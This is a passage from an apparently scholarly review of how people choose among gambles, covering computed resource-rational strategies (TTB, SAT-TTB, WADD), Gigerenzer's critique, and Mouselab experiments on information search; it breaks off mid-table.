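The simulations also include no measure of how much accuracy a saved step is worth. In the problem with gambles A to D, a rule with a relative accuracy of .90 would give up about 6 of the 61 cents that WADD gains over random choice. Whether saving 100 steps justifies that loss depends on how much the decider values avoiding a step. If every payoff were a hundred times larger, the lexicographic rule would have the same relative accuracy and step count, but the loss would be about $6.

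## Calculating the best strategy when looking and thinking cost something

Payne and colleagues could count the steps that a simple rule saves, but they did not put a value on each step, and they compared only strategies that researchers had already thought of. Lieder and colleagues, followed by Krueger and colleagues, addressed both limits by subtracting a fixed amount from the expected value of the chosen gamble for every payoff the decider looks at, then having a computer search for the strategy that leaves the most. If TTB is a good way to choose between gambles, the computer should find it without researchers having to propose it.

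### Deciding as a series of paid looks

In these problems, the decider knows the probability of each outcome, but the computer hides every payoff in a box. The decider loses λ (lambda) points for each box they open. They also know that all payoffs come from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, so they can estimate a gamble's value before opening any of its boxes.

That opinion, the belief state, consists of a mean and a variance for each gamble. If p is the probability of an outcome and v the payoff in its box,

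mean = sum of p × v over the opened boxes + sum of p × m over the closed ones

variance = sum of p² × σ² over the closed boxes.

Opening a box replaces the average payoff m with the actual one and removes that box's share of the variance. The share is proportional to the square of the outcome's probability, so opening a box for an outcome with probability .6 removes nine times as much variance as opening one for an outcome with probability .2.

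After each look, the decider can open another box or stop and take the gamble with the highest mean. The best strategy is the one that makes

expected value of (highest mean on stopping − λ × number of looks)

as large as possible. Computer scientists call this a meta-level Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent moves from state to state by taking actions that bring rewards or costs. Here the states are beliefs and the actions are looks, and "meta-level" means that the problem is how to go about deciding. The value of a belief state b is the larger of two numbers:

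- the highest mean in b, which the decider gets by stopping now
- −λ plus the expected value of the next belief state, if the decider makes the best possible next look and continues sensibly from there.

The decider should stop as soon as the first number is at least as large as the second.

### A worked example

In one example, there are six gambles and four outcomes with probabilities .5, .3, .1 and .1. Payoffs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 75 points, and each look costs 2 points. Before any looks, each gamble's expected value has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 45 points.

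The expected gain from one more look depends on how much the look could move a gamble's mean, s = p × σ, and on the gap d between that mean and the best rival's mean. The gain is s × L(d/s), where L is a function that falls from .40 when the gap is zero to .08 when the gap equals s and .008 when it is twice as large. The table shows one possible search.

| What the decider has found | Most useful next look | Expected gain | Decision |
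|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Any gamble's payoff on the most probable outcome | 15.0 | Look |
| A pays 60 on the most probable outcome, so its mean is 30 | Another gamble's payoff on that outcome | 4.5 | Look |
| B pays 70 on that outcome, so its mean is 35 | A's or B's payoff on the second outcome | 6.7 | Look |
| A pays 100 on the second outcome, so its mean is now 60 | B's payoff on the second outcome | 1.5 | Stop and take A |

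The decider ends with a gamble worth 60 points on average and has spent 6 points on three looks. If A's first payoff had been 120 instead of 60, A would have been worth 60 on average after one look. The next look would have gained less than a point, so the decider would have stopped there. The same principle can therefore lead to a one-reason decision or to weighing two outcomes, depending on what the first boxes contain.

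The calculation in this example covers only the next step, so it can end a search too early. When one gamble is well ahead of the other, any single payoff may be unlikely to reverse their order, but several payoffs together might. The full solution has to consider looking up several payoffs in sequence.

### When reading everything is worth the price

Comparing two fixed strategies shows roughly how large the numbers are. Neither paper makes this comparison, but it follows from their assumptions. One decision maker opens the six boxes for the most probable outcome, as TTB requires, and the other opens all 24 boxes, as WADD requires.

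The highest of six independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.267 standard deviations above the mean. After the first decider has read the top row, the six means have a standard deviation of p_max × σ, where p_max is the highest outcome probability. The chosen gamble is therefore worth 1.267 × σ × p_max on average. After the second decider has read everything, the means have a standard deviation of σ × √Σp², where Σp² is the sum of the squared probabilities, and the chosen gamble is worth 1.267 × σ × √Σp². The extra 18 looks pay for themselves only if a look costs less than

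1.267 × σ × (√Σp² − p_max) / 18.

| Outcome probabilities | Value of reading the top row (σ = 75) | Value of reading everything (σ = 75) | Break-even price per look, σ = 75 | Break-even price per look, σ = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .25, .25, .25, .25 | 23.8 | 47.5 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| .5, .3, .1, .1 | 47.5 | 57.0 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| .7, .1, .1, .1 | 66.5 | 68.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| .9 and three of .033 | 85.5 | 85.7 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

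When one outcome has a probability of .9, reading the other 18 boxes gains about a fifth of a point, so almost any deduction per look makes TTB the better of the two strategies. When the outcomes are equally likely, reading those boxes doubles the value of the choice. If each look then deducts 1 point, reading every box nets 23.5 points, compared with 17.8 for TTB, which reads only one row. If each look deducts 2 points, the deductions for reading all 24 boxes slightly exceed the points gained, and TTB still nets 11.8.

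People can also use other plans. For example, someone might read the top row and then open a few more boxes for only the two gambles that look best so far, which keeps most of the gain with far fewer looks. The computed strategies take advantage of such plans.

### The first attempt

The exact solution would take too much computation to find. Lieder and colleagues used seven gambles with four outcomes each, and the resulting 28 boxes can be open or closed in about 268 million combinations, each with countless possible payoffs. They instead used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error on simulated problems. The program learned to estimate the long-run value of each possible look from a weighted combination of features, including the two highest means so far, the uncertainty about them, the probability of the outcome in question and the expected gain from that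 one look. It trained on 4,000 low-stakes and 4,000 high-stakes problems.

The simulated decider behaved very differently at low and high stakes:

| Problems | What the simulated decider did |
|---|---|
| Low stakes, high dispersion | TTB on 100% of problems |
| Low stakes, low dispersion | Random choice on 56%, a mixture of TTB and satisficing on 24%, TTB on 20% |
| High stakes, high dispersion | Opened 23.7 of the 28 boxes on average |
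| High stakes, low dispersion | Opened 24.8 of the 28 boxes on average |

At high stakes, the simulated decider used none of the frugal strategies and obtained 99% of the best possible expected payoff, compared with 87% at low stakes. It followed WADD strictly on only 3% of high-stakes problems. On the rest, it skipped a few outcomes, mostly the unlikely ones of a gamble that was already certain to win.

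These predictions do not follow from the stated figures, though they fit the intuition that small decisions deserve simple rules. Payoffs between 1 and 25 cents average 13 cents, so the best possible gamble is worth at most 12 cents more than a random one. TTB requires seven looks, which cost 21 cents at Lieder and colleagues' price of about 3 cents each. Anyone paying that price would do better choosing at random on every low-stakes problem. At high stakes and high dispersion, reading all the boxes below the top row would cost 63 cents and add a cent or two to the expected payoff.

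Either the program had not learned the best strategy, or the penalty for looking and thinking in the simulation did not match the one in the paper. Lieder and colleagues acknowledge that they did not know how close their approximation came to the optimum and that having to fit the penalty to their participants' behaviour was another limitation. Their study shows that a program can arrive at recognizable strategies such as TTB without being given them, but it is poor evidence that TTB is the best strategy in the conditions where the program used it.

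### A better search

Krueger and colleagues changed both the search method and the task. Each problem had six gambles and four outcomes, and the payoffs had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 75 or 150. The researchers set λ directly by charging participants 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points per look, instead of inferring it from behaviour. They also varied the dispersion of the outcome probabilities across five levels, from nearly equal to dominated by one outcome. Combining the charges, standard deviations and levels of dispersion made 50 kinds of problem.

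Their method, Bayesian meta-level policy search, scores each possible look by combining three estimates of what it is worth:

- the gain from making this one look and then stopping
- the gain from learning everything about the gamble in question
- the gain from learning everything about all the gambles.

The first estimate ignores later looks and is usually too low. The third is too high because it includes the benefit of opening every box, not just one. At the start of the worked example, the three estimates for a look at the most probable outcome are 15, 18 and 57 points. The true value lies between the extremes, so the method takes a weighted average of the three and subtracts a weighted cost. It then makes the look with the highest score, as long as looking seems worthwhile.

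For each kind of problem, the program tried 500 sets of weights, tested each on 10,000 simulated decisions, and kept the set that earned the most. Krueger and colleagues describe the resulting strategy as approximately optimal. It is the best the program found among strategies that fit this scoring formula, so a better strategy may exist, but this is a stronger result than ranking ten strategies from the earlier literature.

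### The strategies that emerged

The program produces only sequences of looks, so Krueger and colleagues had to identify the rules themselves. They recorded which of the 24 boxes the simulated decider opened on each problem, sorted the rows from most to least probable, and grouped similar patterns with a standard clustering method. They found four groups, and asking the method for more groups only produced near-duplicates.

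Two were familiar. In one group the decider opened the whole top row and nothing else, which is TTB, and in the other nearly all the boxes, which is WADD. The other two were new:

- **SAT-TTB** combines satisficing with TTB. The decider reads payoffs for the most probable outcome only, one gamble at a time, and takes the first gamble that pays enough.
- **SAT-TTB+** begins the same way, with some or all of the top row. The decider then reads the second most probable outcome for one or more of the most promising gambles.

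A short calculation explains where SAT-TTB comes from. Suppose one outcome has a probability of .9 and σ is 75, so that the other rows are not worth reading at any of the positive costs. The decider compares the cost of a look with the expected gain from finding a higher payoff in the top row. As the best payoff so far rises, that gain falls until it no longer covers the cost. This happens at about 134 points when a look costs 1 point, 112 when it costs 2, 88 when it costs 4 and 61 when it costs 8.

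When opening a box costs 1 point, the decider opens an average of 5.5 of the six boxes and stops before the last one on only 17% of problems. At 8 points, the decider opens an average of 3.6 boxes and stops early on 69% of problems. If no payoff clears the threshold early, the decider opens the whole row, and an observer would call that TTB. Under these assumptions, TTB and SAT-TTB are the same strategy, and the payoffs found determine which one an observer sees. Always opening the whole row is never quite the best plan when looking costs something, because a very high payoff makes further looking pointless, but TTB comes very close to the best plan when the price is low.

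SAT-TTB+ is a much looser category. Krueger and colleagues count any pattern that includes boxes from the top row and at least one other row, as long as no row has more open boxes than a more probable one. That covers a decider who opens two boxes and one who opens most of the table. They describe both new strategies as previously unknown, but SAT-TTB+ resembles the combination in Payne and colleagues' simulation, where the decider eliminates gambles that are weak on the most probable outcomes and weighs the remaining ones. The clustering uses only which boxes the decider opened, not how the decider combined their contents, so equal weighting and WADD would look the same.

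### How stakes, dispersion and price change the strategy

The frequencies of the four strategies changed with each feature of the problems. The computed predictions were:

| Change | Effect on the computed strategy |
|---|---|
| Higher stakes | Less SAT-TTB, more SAT-TTB+ |
| Higher dispersion | Steadily more TTB; SAT-TTB+ is most common when dispersion is low |
| No price for looking | Usually WADD, which is very rare at any other price |
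| Price rising from 1 to 8 points | Less TTB and SAT-TTB+, more SAT-TTB |

The break-even prices explain the effect of dispersion. When probabilities are equal and looks cost 1 point, the computed strategy almost never used WADD, even though the break-even prices suggest that reading everything should beat TTB. SAT-TTB+ beats both because gambles that do badly on the first rows are unlikely to recover, so the decider can leave their remaining boxes closed and save several points.

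For a decider who cares only about points, stakes and price affect the best strategy only through their ratio. Doubling both the spread of the payoffs and the price of a look doubles every gain and every cost, so the best strategy stays the same. A problem with σ = 150 and a price of 2 is therefore equivalent to one with σ = 75 and a price of 1. Only 30 of the 50 kinds of problem are distinct for such a decider. The equivalence may not hold for people, because the effort of clicking and remembering does not double when the points do.

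Krueger and colleagues also predicted the pattern of looks, which researchers can compare with people's behaviour without first sorting that behaviour into named strategies. The computed strategy mostly compares gambles on one outcome at a time, and does so more as dispersion or the price of looking rises and less as stakes rise. Higher dispersion concentrates looks on fewer outcomes but spreads them more evenly over the gambles. A higher price makes looks less even across both outcomes and gambles, and higher stakes make them more even across both. People in the matching experiment adapted in broadly the same directions, though the published version, *Identifying Resource-Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (2024), adds that their choice of strategy did not always make full use of the problem's structure.

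The calculation treats every look as equally demanding, even though someone using WADD must then multiply and add. It therefore probably understates the advantage of one-reason rules. Lieder and colleagues wrote that a thorough answer would need a model of working memory.

### Is a constrained optimum the right standard?

Gigerenzer rejects this way of defining rationality, and he objects partly to the name. Herbert Simon called the study of how people decide with limited time and knowledge "bounded rationality". In *The rationality wars* (2024), Gigerenzer complains that supporters of classical rational choice took over the term and made it mean optimization under constraints, which is finding the best solution once the costs of information and thinking are part of the problem. He writes in *From bounded rationality to ecological rationality* (2024) that economists "hijacked" it. This complaint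 does not bear on whether the calculation is useful, and Krueger and colleagues call their own standard "resource rationality" instead.

A more serious objection is that the method can handle only some kinds of problem. Gigerenzer distinguishes four situations. Under risk, as in a lottery, the decider knows everything relevant. Under ambiguity, only the probabilities are unknown. Under uncertainty, nobody can list all the outcomes and consequences in advance, as when a company introduces a new product. An intractable problem is well defined, but no person or computer can find the best solution. An example is finding the shortest round trip through 61 towns, because there are more possible trips than the estimated number of atoms in the universe. In Gigerenzer's view, optimization has a place only in the first two situations. In the other two, people can solve a smaller version of the problem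 and hope that the solution carries over, or study which simple methods work on the original.

The gamble tables are problems of risk, so results from them cannot settle how anyone should decide on a new product. This objection does not weaken the results for problems of the same kind, and it applies equally to Payne and colleagues' simulations, which supply much of the case for simple rules in gambling.

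The next objection, which Collins relays in *Gerd Gigerenzer's Rationality for Mortals*, is that finding the best strategy under realistic limits takes more brainpower than finding it without them. For example, calculating six expected values takes 24 multiplications, but Krueger and colleagues' program simulated 5 million decisions for each kind of problem to find out which multiplications to skip. Collins also raises the problem that deciding how to decide leads to an infinite regress, which Johnson and Payne had recognized.

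Krueger and colleagues concede that resource-rational decision making is itself intractable and that people almost certainly cannot achieve it perfectly. They reply that the optimum is a benchmark for judging decisions, not a description of how people make them. A chess program can identify a mistake even though no human player could have done its calculations. The strategies the search finds are also much simpler than the search itself. Someone using SAT-TTB needs to know the most probable outcome and have a rough idea of what counts as a good payoff.

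This reply doesn't explain how people acquire good strategies, though Krueger and colleagues suggest evolution and learning. Lieder and Griffiths had already proposed a theory of the learning part in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*. In their model, a person has a set of strategies and learns from experience to predict how well each will do on a given kind of problem and how much time and effort it will take. The person then uses the strategy with the best predicted trade-off on a new problem. Someone who has often used TTB when one outcome was very likely would have learned that it is quick there and loses little, and would not need to calculate the value of each look. The theory avoids the regress by replacing a calculation with a learned prediction. However, it takes the set of strategies as given, while the search method builds them from single looks. Learning from few cases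 also brings back estimation error, now about strategies instead of cues.

In *Fast-and-frugal heuristics*, Katsikopoulos and Gigerenzer (2025) aim to correct common misconceptions about simple rules. Fu and Sridharan draw on that article and an earlier essay by Gigerenzer to argue against treating heuristics as approximations to an optimum. They write that such accounts depart from Simon's definition, have little support in human decision making, fail to explain less-is-more effects under uncertainty, and reveal nothing about the decision process.

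The criticism about less-is-more effects is fair for the gamble models, because the probabilities are given and there is no estimation error to avoid. Gigerenzer and Sturm (2011), in *How (far) can rationality be naturalized?*, call the trade-off between accuracy and effort the standard defence of simple rules, but base their own defence on ecological rationality. The criticism about process is weaker against Krueger and colleagues, whose method predicts every look, so researchers can compare its predictions with a person's clicks.

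The resource-rational approach also applies when probabilities are unknown. *Heuristics from bounded meta-learned inference* (2022) describes a model that learns, with limited resources, how to judge which of two options scores higher. If the model knows the correct ranking of the attributes, it learns to make one-reason decisions. If it knows only their directions, it learns equal weighting, and if it knows neither, it learns to combine several attributes with different weights. The first two conditions match what a person needs to know to use TTB and tallying. The results also give a reason for using simple rules that depends more on what the decider already knows than on the effort of looking.

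The remaining disagreement is about how far to trust a calculation whose assumptions may be wrong. SAT-TTB illustrates the risk. Suppose again that an outcome has a probability of .9 and each look costs 8 points, but the decider believes the payoffs have a standard deviation of 75 when it is really 150. The table gives the average number of points left after paying for the looks.

| Actual standard deviation | TTB | SAT-TTB, stopping at 61 points | SAT-TTB with the best threshold |
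|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 38 | 49 | 49 (threshold 61) |
| 150 | 123 | 113 | 130 (threshold 176) |

When the decider's belief about the range of payoffs is correct, the calculated threshold earns about 11 points more than TTB. When it is wrong, the decider settles for mediocre payoffs and ends up 10 points behind someone who follows TTB and reads the whole row, because TTB does not depend on knowing the range. A defender of resource rationality would answer that a decider who is unsure of the range should include that doubt in the calculation and revise the threshold after seeing the first few payoffs. That would work here, where only one number is unknown, but Gigerenzer's objection concerns situations in which nobody can list the unknowns.

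## Experiments that track which information people look at

TTB and WADD often lead to the same choice of gamble, but WADD requires reading far more payoffs. Psychologists therefore use a program called Mouselab to track what people look at. It hides each number in a decision table behind a box on the screen. Participants open the boxes with the mouse, and the program logs which ones they open and in what order.

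### What Mouselab records

In the version that Payne and colleagues used, boxes hid both the probabilities and the payoffs. A box opened when the cursor entered it and closed when the cursor left, so participants saw one number at a time. The program timed each look to a sixtieth of a second. Payne and colleagues estimated that moving the mouse between boxes takes less than a tenth of a second, so the pace depends mainly on how long people take to decide where to look. In the later experiments by Lieder and colleagues and Krueger and colleagues, participants clicked a box to reveal a payoff, which then stayed in view, and the probabilities were visible from the start.

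Payne and colleagues summarized each log with eight measures. They counted the looks, including repeat visits to the same box, and recorded the total time spent looking and the average time per look. They calculated the share of time spent on the most probable outcome and the share spent on the probabilities. Two further measures showed how unevenly a person divided the time among the gambles and among the outcomes. The last measure, the search index, shows whether someone reads one gamble at a time or compares the gambles on one outcome at a time:

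search index = (moves within a gamble − moves within an outcome) / (moves within a gamble + moves within an outcome)

A move within a gamble goes from one of its payoffs to another. A move within an outcome goes from one gamble's payoff to another's on the same outcome. The table shows what different strategies imply for six gambles with four outcomes and visible probabilities.

| Strategy | Boxes opened | Share of looks on the most probable outcome | Search index |
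|---|---|---|---|
| TTB | 6 | 100% | −1 |
| SAT-TTB (stop at the first good payoff in the top row) | 1 to 6 | 100% | −1 |
| WADD or equal weighting, one gamble at a time | 24 | 25% | +1 |

The meaning of an index of zero depends on the table's dimensions. With six gambles and four outcomes, each box shares its gamble with three other boxes and its outcome with five, so someone who opened boxes at random would score about (3 − 5)/8 = −.25 rather than zero. Comparing conditions that use the same table avoids this problem.

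### Sixteen students with and without a time limit

In 1988, Payne and colleagues published two experiments along with their simulation of ten strategies. In the first, 16 students at Duke University chose among four gambles, each with four possible outcomes and payoffs from 1 cent to $9.99. Each student saw ten problems with low dispersion and ten with high dispersion, once with no time limit and once with a limit of 15 seconds, all in random order. In pilot tests, people with no limit had taken about 50 seconds per problem. At the end, the computer picked one problem at random, and the student played their chosen gamble for real money.

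In the simulation, equal weighting, which means reading one gamble at a time, did well at low dispersion. The lexicographic rule, which means comparing gambles on one outcome, did well at high dispersion and lost less accuracy than WADD when time was short. If the students adapted well, their search should therefore have moved towards comparing gambles by outcome when dispersion was high and when they were under time pressure.

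| Measure | No limit | 15 seconds | Low dispersion | High dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks | 35.0 | 16.7 | 28.9 | 23.8 |
| Seconds spent looking | 25.7 | 8.1 | 19.2 | 14.6 |
| Seconds per look | .67 | .49 | .60 | .57 |
| Share of time on the most probable outcome | .37 | .40 | .34 | .44 |
| Search index | −.22 | −.28 | −.12 | −.37 |

With the time limit, the students made less than half as many looks, spent less time on each one and concentrated slightly more on the most probable outcome. Their search also shifted slightly towards comparing gambles by outcome (p = .059). Dispersion had about four times as large an effect on the search index as the time limit did.

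The effect of dispersion is the more interesting result because a wish to save effort cannot explain it. Dispersion had hardly changed the number of steps the simulated rules took. The same student searched differently from one problem to the next, which suggests that the students were trying to choose well and not just quickly.

Few of the students can have been using TTB strictly, though. With hidden probabilities, a person using TTB needs eight looks, four to find the most probable outcome and four to compare the payoffs for that outcome. Even with high dispersion and a 15-second limit, the students averaged about 15.5 looks. With high dispersion and no limit, they averaged about 31, more than the 20 boxes on the screen, so they were reopening boxes. They spent about a quarter of their time on the probabilities, which make up a fifth of the boxes, so they were not ignoring the probabilities.

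Payne and colleagues scored the choices by relative accuracy, as in the simulation.

| | No limit | 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First 20 problems | .63 | .33 |
| Last 20 problems | .61 | .63 |

The time limit halved the students' accuracy at first, but by the second half of the session they chose as well in 15 seconds as they did with unlimited time, while looking at information about half as many times. On high-dispersion problems without a limit, the students scored .60, while the lexicographic rule scored .90 in the simulation on problems generated in the same way. Part of that gap may reflect taste, since a cautious person can reasonably prefer a safer gamble with a lower expected value. Payne and colleagues called expected value a first approximation to the best choice.

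They also checked whether students who searched in the recommended way chose better. In the last 20 problems, reading one gamble at a time correlated with higher accuracy in three of the four conditions (correlations between .30 and .41). The exception was the condition with a time limit and high dispersion, where the correlation was −.20. The simulation had predicted this exception, but the correlation was not significant at the usual threshold (p = .08). In the first 20 problems, none of the four correlations was significant.

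These significance tests also overstate how certain it is that other people would respond in the same way. After removing each student's average, they treat the 640 decisions as separate pieces of evidence, although only 16 students made them.

### A looser deadline

The second experiment repeated the first with ten students and a limit of 25 seconds. The limit again reduced the number of looks from 37.3 to 23.2 and the time per look from .65 to .56 seconds. It raised the share of time on the most probable outcome only from .31 to .33 and did not change the search index. Dispersion had much the same effect as before, moving the index from .12 to −.13.

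Payne and colleagues suggested that people respond to time pressure in a fixed order. They first speed up, then concentrate on the most important information, and change their strategy only if that is not enough. This order is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from comparing two small groups that differed even without a deadline. With unlimited time, the average search index was −.22 in the first group and about zero in the second, a larger difference than any effect of the time limit. Ettlin, Bröder and Henninger (2014) write in *A new task format for investigating information search and organization* that later research on time pressure has not always agreed with Payne and colleagues' results.

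### When delay costs money

In many real decisions, delay is harmful even before any deadline arrives, as when a good offer may go to someone else. In *When time is money* (1996), Payne, Bettman and Mary Frances Luce studied choices in which the payoff shrank or an opportunity could disappear while the person was thinking. They first ran a simulation, in which the lexicographic rule was very attractive under this kind of pressure. Their two experiments then varied how much participants stood to lose by delaying, the dispersion of the probabilities and the correlation among the outcomes, meaning whether a gamble that pays well on one outcome tends to pay well on others. They also told participants either to aim for accuracy or to save effort.

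People mostly adapted to the cost of delay, but they did worse when two features of the situation called for opposite responses. When delay cost money, people told to aim for accuracy had a lower expected payoff than people told to save effort, probably because people take an instruction to be accurate as an instruction to look longer, and the extra looking cost more than it gained.

People therefore do not always work out the cost of time for themselves, even when they are trying to do well.

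### Two hundred people and two levels of stakes

Lieder and colleagues varied the stakes as well as dispersion. They recruited 200 people online, who each played 20 games with seven gambles per game. Ten games had low stakes (payoffs up to 25 cents) and ten had high stakes (up to $9.99). At each level, half the games had high dispersion and half had low. There was no time limit and no charge for opening a box.

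The researchers classified each game by strategy, based on which boxes the person had opened. A game counted as take-the-best (TTB) if the person opened the whole row for the most probable outcome and nothing else. It counted as weighted additive (WADD) only if the person opened all 28 boxes, one gamble at a time. The table gives the percentage of games in each category.

| Strategy | High stakes, high dispersion | High stakes, low dispersion | Low stakes, high dispersion | Low stakes, low dispersion |
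|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTB | 39 | 6 | 45 | 11 |
| SAT-TTB | 7 | 5 | 14 | 15 |
| Random choice (no boxes opened) | 4 | 4 | 11 | 13 |
| Two most probable outcomes only | 3 | 9 | 3 | 10 |
| WADD | 3 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Satisficing | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| None of these | 42 | 64 | 23 | 45 |

People used take-the-best four to six times as often when one outcome was very likely, even though looking was free and they had unlimited time. The share of clicks on the most probable outcome rose from 40% to 71%. This is strong evidence that people use take-the-best when it suits the problem.

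Higher stakes had a weaker effect in the expected direction. At high stakes, people used TTB, SAT-TTB and random choice less often and WADD more often, and they came closer to the best available expected value. But raising the top payoff forty-fold added only 3.4 looks per game for people, compared with 19.6 for Lieder and colleagues' program, which had learned when further looks were worthwhile. They suggested that people may have responded less because each additional dollar is worth less to them than the one before.

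There are two other reasons not to read much into this gap. First, the computer paid out only one of each person's 20 games, so an extra dollar in a high-stakes game was worth 5 cents on average, but the program assumed that people treated every game as if they would receive its payoff. Second, the program was a poor benchmark when both stakes and dispersion were high. It opened far more boxes than was worthwhile at its assumed cost per look, so the people who stopped after the top row made the better decision.

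In 43% of all games, shown in the last row of the table, people's behavior fitted none of the six definitions, which limits what we can conclude from the experiment about strategies. If random choice does not count as a strategy, the named ones cover just under half of the games. The definitions are strict, so a person who opened the top row and then checked one more payoff for the leading gamble did not count as using TTB. Some of the unclassified games were probably near misses like this, but the table doesn't show how many. The unclassified share was highest, at 64%, when stakes were high and dispersion was low, which is where simple rules are least suitable.

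### Fifty kinds of problem

Krueger and colleagues tested their computed strategies with 2,368 people recruited online. Mouselab experiments typically have 20 to 40 participants, and the largest one the researchers knew of had 255. They assigned each person to one of the 50 kinds of problem, and each person made 20 choices. Participants earned 50 cents plus a bonus that depended on their points and averaged $3.25, for about ten minutes of work.

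Krueger and colleagues grouped people's looks with the clustering method they had used on the computed strategies and found the same four patterns: TTB, WADD, SAT-TTB and SAT-TTB+ (looking at the top row, then at more payoffs for the most promising gambles). They also found a fifth pattern, choosing without opening any box, which never appeared in the computed strategies.

The table shows how people's use of these strategies changed with the problem. The percentages are changes in the odds of using a strategy (the chance of using it divided by the chance of not using it), calculated from the regression slopes that Krueger and colleagues report.

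| Change in the problem | What people did | What the computed strategy did |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of payoffs doubled | Odds of SAT-TTB fell by about 37%, odds of SAT-TTB+ rose by about 30% | Same directions |
| Higher dispersion | More TTB, less random choice | More TTB, but SAT-TTB+ at low dispersion, where people often chose at random |
| Each extra point on the fee | Odds of SAT-TTB rose by about 30%, odds of SAT-TTB+ fell by about 10% and of TTB by about 5% | Same directions |
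| No fee | SAT-TTB+ more often than WADD | Usually WADD |

The agreement is impressive because each person saw only one kind of problem and could not compare it with others. But it is somewhat weaker than it looks, because Krueger and colleagues left out random choices and patterns that fitted no definition when they plotted people's strategies against the computed ones. SAT-TTB+ is also a very loose category, which makes agreement easier to find.

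People opened more boxes when the stakes were higher and fewer when the fee was higher, as they should have. They opened slightly fewer when dispersion was higher, but this could have been chance (p = .098). The direction of people's search changed as predicted in every respect that Krueger and colleagues measured. People compared gambles by outcome more when dispersion or the fee rose and less when the stakes rose, though overall they did so less than the computed strategy.

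People differed most clearly from the computed strategy in how much they looked at, opening an average of 3.80 fewer boxes per problem. They were less likely to open every box even when looking was free.

### Where the missing points went

On average, people earned 57.1% as many points as the computed strategy. Krueger and colleagues divided the shortfall, about 43 points for every 100 the computed strategy earned, into four parts.

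| Source of the loss | Share of the gap | Points lost per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Looking less, as if each look had an extra hidden cost | 23.0% | 10 |
| Not choosing the best gamble given what they had seen | 6.8% | 3 |
| Choosing at random when they should have looked | 37.2% | 16 |
| Other poor choices of strategy | 25.8% | 11 |
| Carrying out the right strategy imperfectly | 7.2% | 3 |

The first line is the hardest to interpret. To estimate it, Krueger and colleagues gave the computed strategy an extra cost per look, set so that it opened as many boxes as people did. This assumes that people were right to look less, given the effort of clicking and thinking. They point out that people may instead have looked less than they should have. The method would count any such error as part of the extra cost, so the 23% cannot show that people's behaviour was rational.

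The largest single loss came from people who chose without looking at any information. Some of them may have misjudged the value of looking, but others may just have wanted to finish, since the basic payment did not depend on their choices and choosing at random is the fastest way through 20 problems. Krueger and colleagues also analysed the data without the people who had chosen at random in more than half of their problems.

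By contrast, people made good use of the payoffs they saw. Only about 3 of the 43 missing points came from picking a gamble other than the one that looked best on the opened payoffs. People therefore lost little through errors in the arithmetic that simple rules avoid, perhaps because they rarely opened enough boxes to need much of it. Nearly all the losses from imperfect execution came from SAT-TTB+, the strategy that leaves the most decisions open.

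These figures come from the 2022 version of the study. The abstract of the 2024 article, *Identifying Resource-Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, has largely the same conclusions but omits the earlier statement that people tend to collect too little information. That change makes sense if we don't know how much hidden effort looking takes, because then we can't say how much information would have been enough.

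### How the boxes affect the search

Mouselab can change the behaviour it records. *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, which used eye tracking instead, notes that opening boxes with a mouse takes more effort than moving one's eyes, and that this can alter how people process information. If each look takes more effort, strategies that need few looks become more attractive, so Mouselab may encourage the one-reason search that researchers are looking for. *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* mentions a related worry, that Mouselab encourages more deliberate thinking, but notes that direct comparisons with eye tracking in risky choice have found little systematic difference. It cites work by Lohse and Johnson for this finding, while the first paper cites work by them for the extra effort.

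A finding from outside decision research supports the worry about effort. Ettlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Ballard, Hayhoe and Pelz in which people copied a pattern of blocks. People glanced back at the pattern less and relied more on memory when it was further away. Clicking on a box takes more effort than a glance, and in the 1988 version people also had to remember each number after its box closed.

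Fees for clicking add to this effect. In Krueger and colleagues' experiment, a higher fee made people more likely to use SAT-TTB, the strategy that uses the least information short of choosing at random. Results obtained with a fee therefore cannot show how often people would use one-reason rules when information is free. Lieder and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on that question because clicking was free, and people used TTB in 39% to 45% of high-dispersion games. But they still had to click to see each payoff, so only experiments that keep all the information in view can rule out an effect of the boxes.

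The layout of the table also affects how people search. Ettlin and colleagues report that people tend to search in the direction they read. People compare options attribute by attribute more when each row contains one attribute than when each row contains one option. Payne and colleagues gave each gamble a row, so reading from left to right meant reading one gamble at a time. Lieder and colleagues and Krueger and colleagues gave each outcome a row, so reading from left to right meant comparing the gambles on one outcome, which is the first step of TTB. The later layout may have made TTB look more common than it otherwise would, but it cannot explain why people used TTB more at high dispersion, because the layout stayed the same throughout each experiment.

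The strategy people use also depends on whether they can take notes and rearrange the information. Ettlin and colleagues describe a study by Eloise Coupey in which some participants had pen and paper and could do both. Of those, 94% used a compensatory strategy that evaluates one option at a time, compared with 40% of the participants who could not take notes. Many people who seem to prefer a simple rule may therefore be avoiding strain on their memory. Outside the laboratory, people can often write things down, but they usually have to collect and organize the facts themselves.

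Records of what people look at don't show how they use the information. Someone who opens only the top row has probably based their decision on that row, but Lieder and colleagues did not check whether the person then chose the gamble with the highest payoff in it. Krueger and colleagues included this in their definition of TTB. Mohnert, Pachur and Lieder, in *What's in the Adaptive Toolbox and How Do People Choose From It?*, describe an apparent paradox in this research. Search records suggest that people often simplify, yet models of simple rules do not predict their choices very accurately. One proposed explanation is that people switch between several rules, so no single rule fits all their choices.

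## Experiments that infer strategies from people's choices

Other researchers infer strategies from people's choices instead of how they search for information. They present options for which TTB, WADD and tallying predict different choices, then work out which strategy best matches each person's choices. Most of these experiments use inference problems, such as judging which company's shares will earn more, so they test TTB in the kind of task it was designed for.

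### Matching a person to a strategy

Suppose four yes/no cues have validities of .80, .75, .70 and .62, which give log-odds weights of 1.39, 1.10, 0.85 and 0.49. The table shows three pairs of options, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and the answer each strategy gives.

| | Option A | Option B | TTB | WADD | Tallying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 | A | A (1.39 against 1.34) | B |
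| Pair 2 | 1 0 0 1 | 0 1 1 0 | A | B (1.88 against 1.95) | guess |
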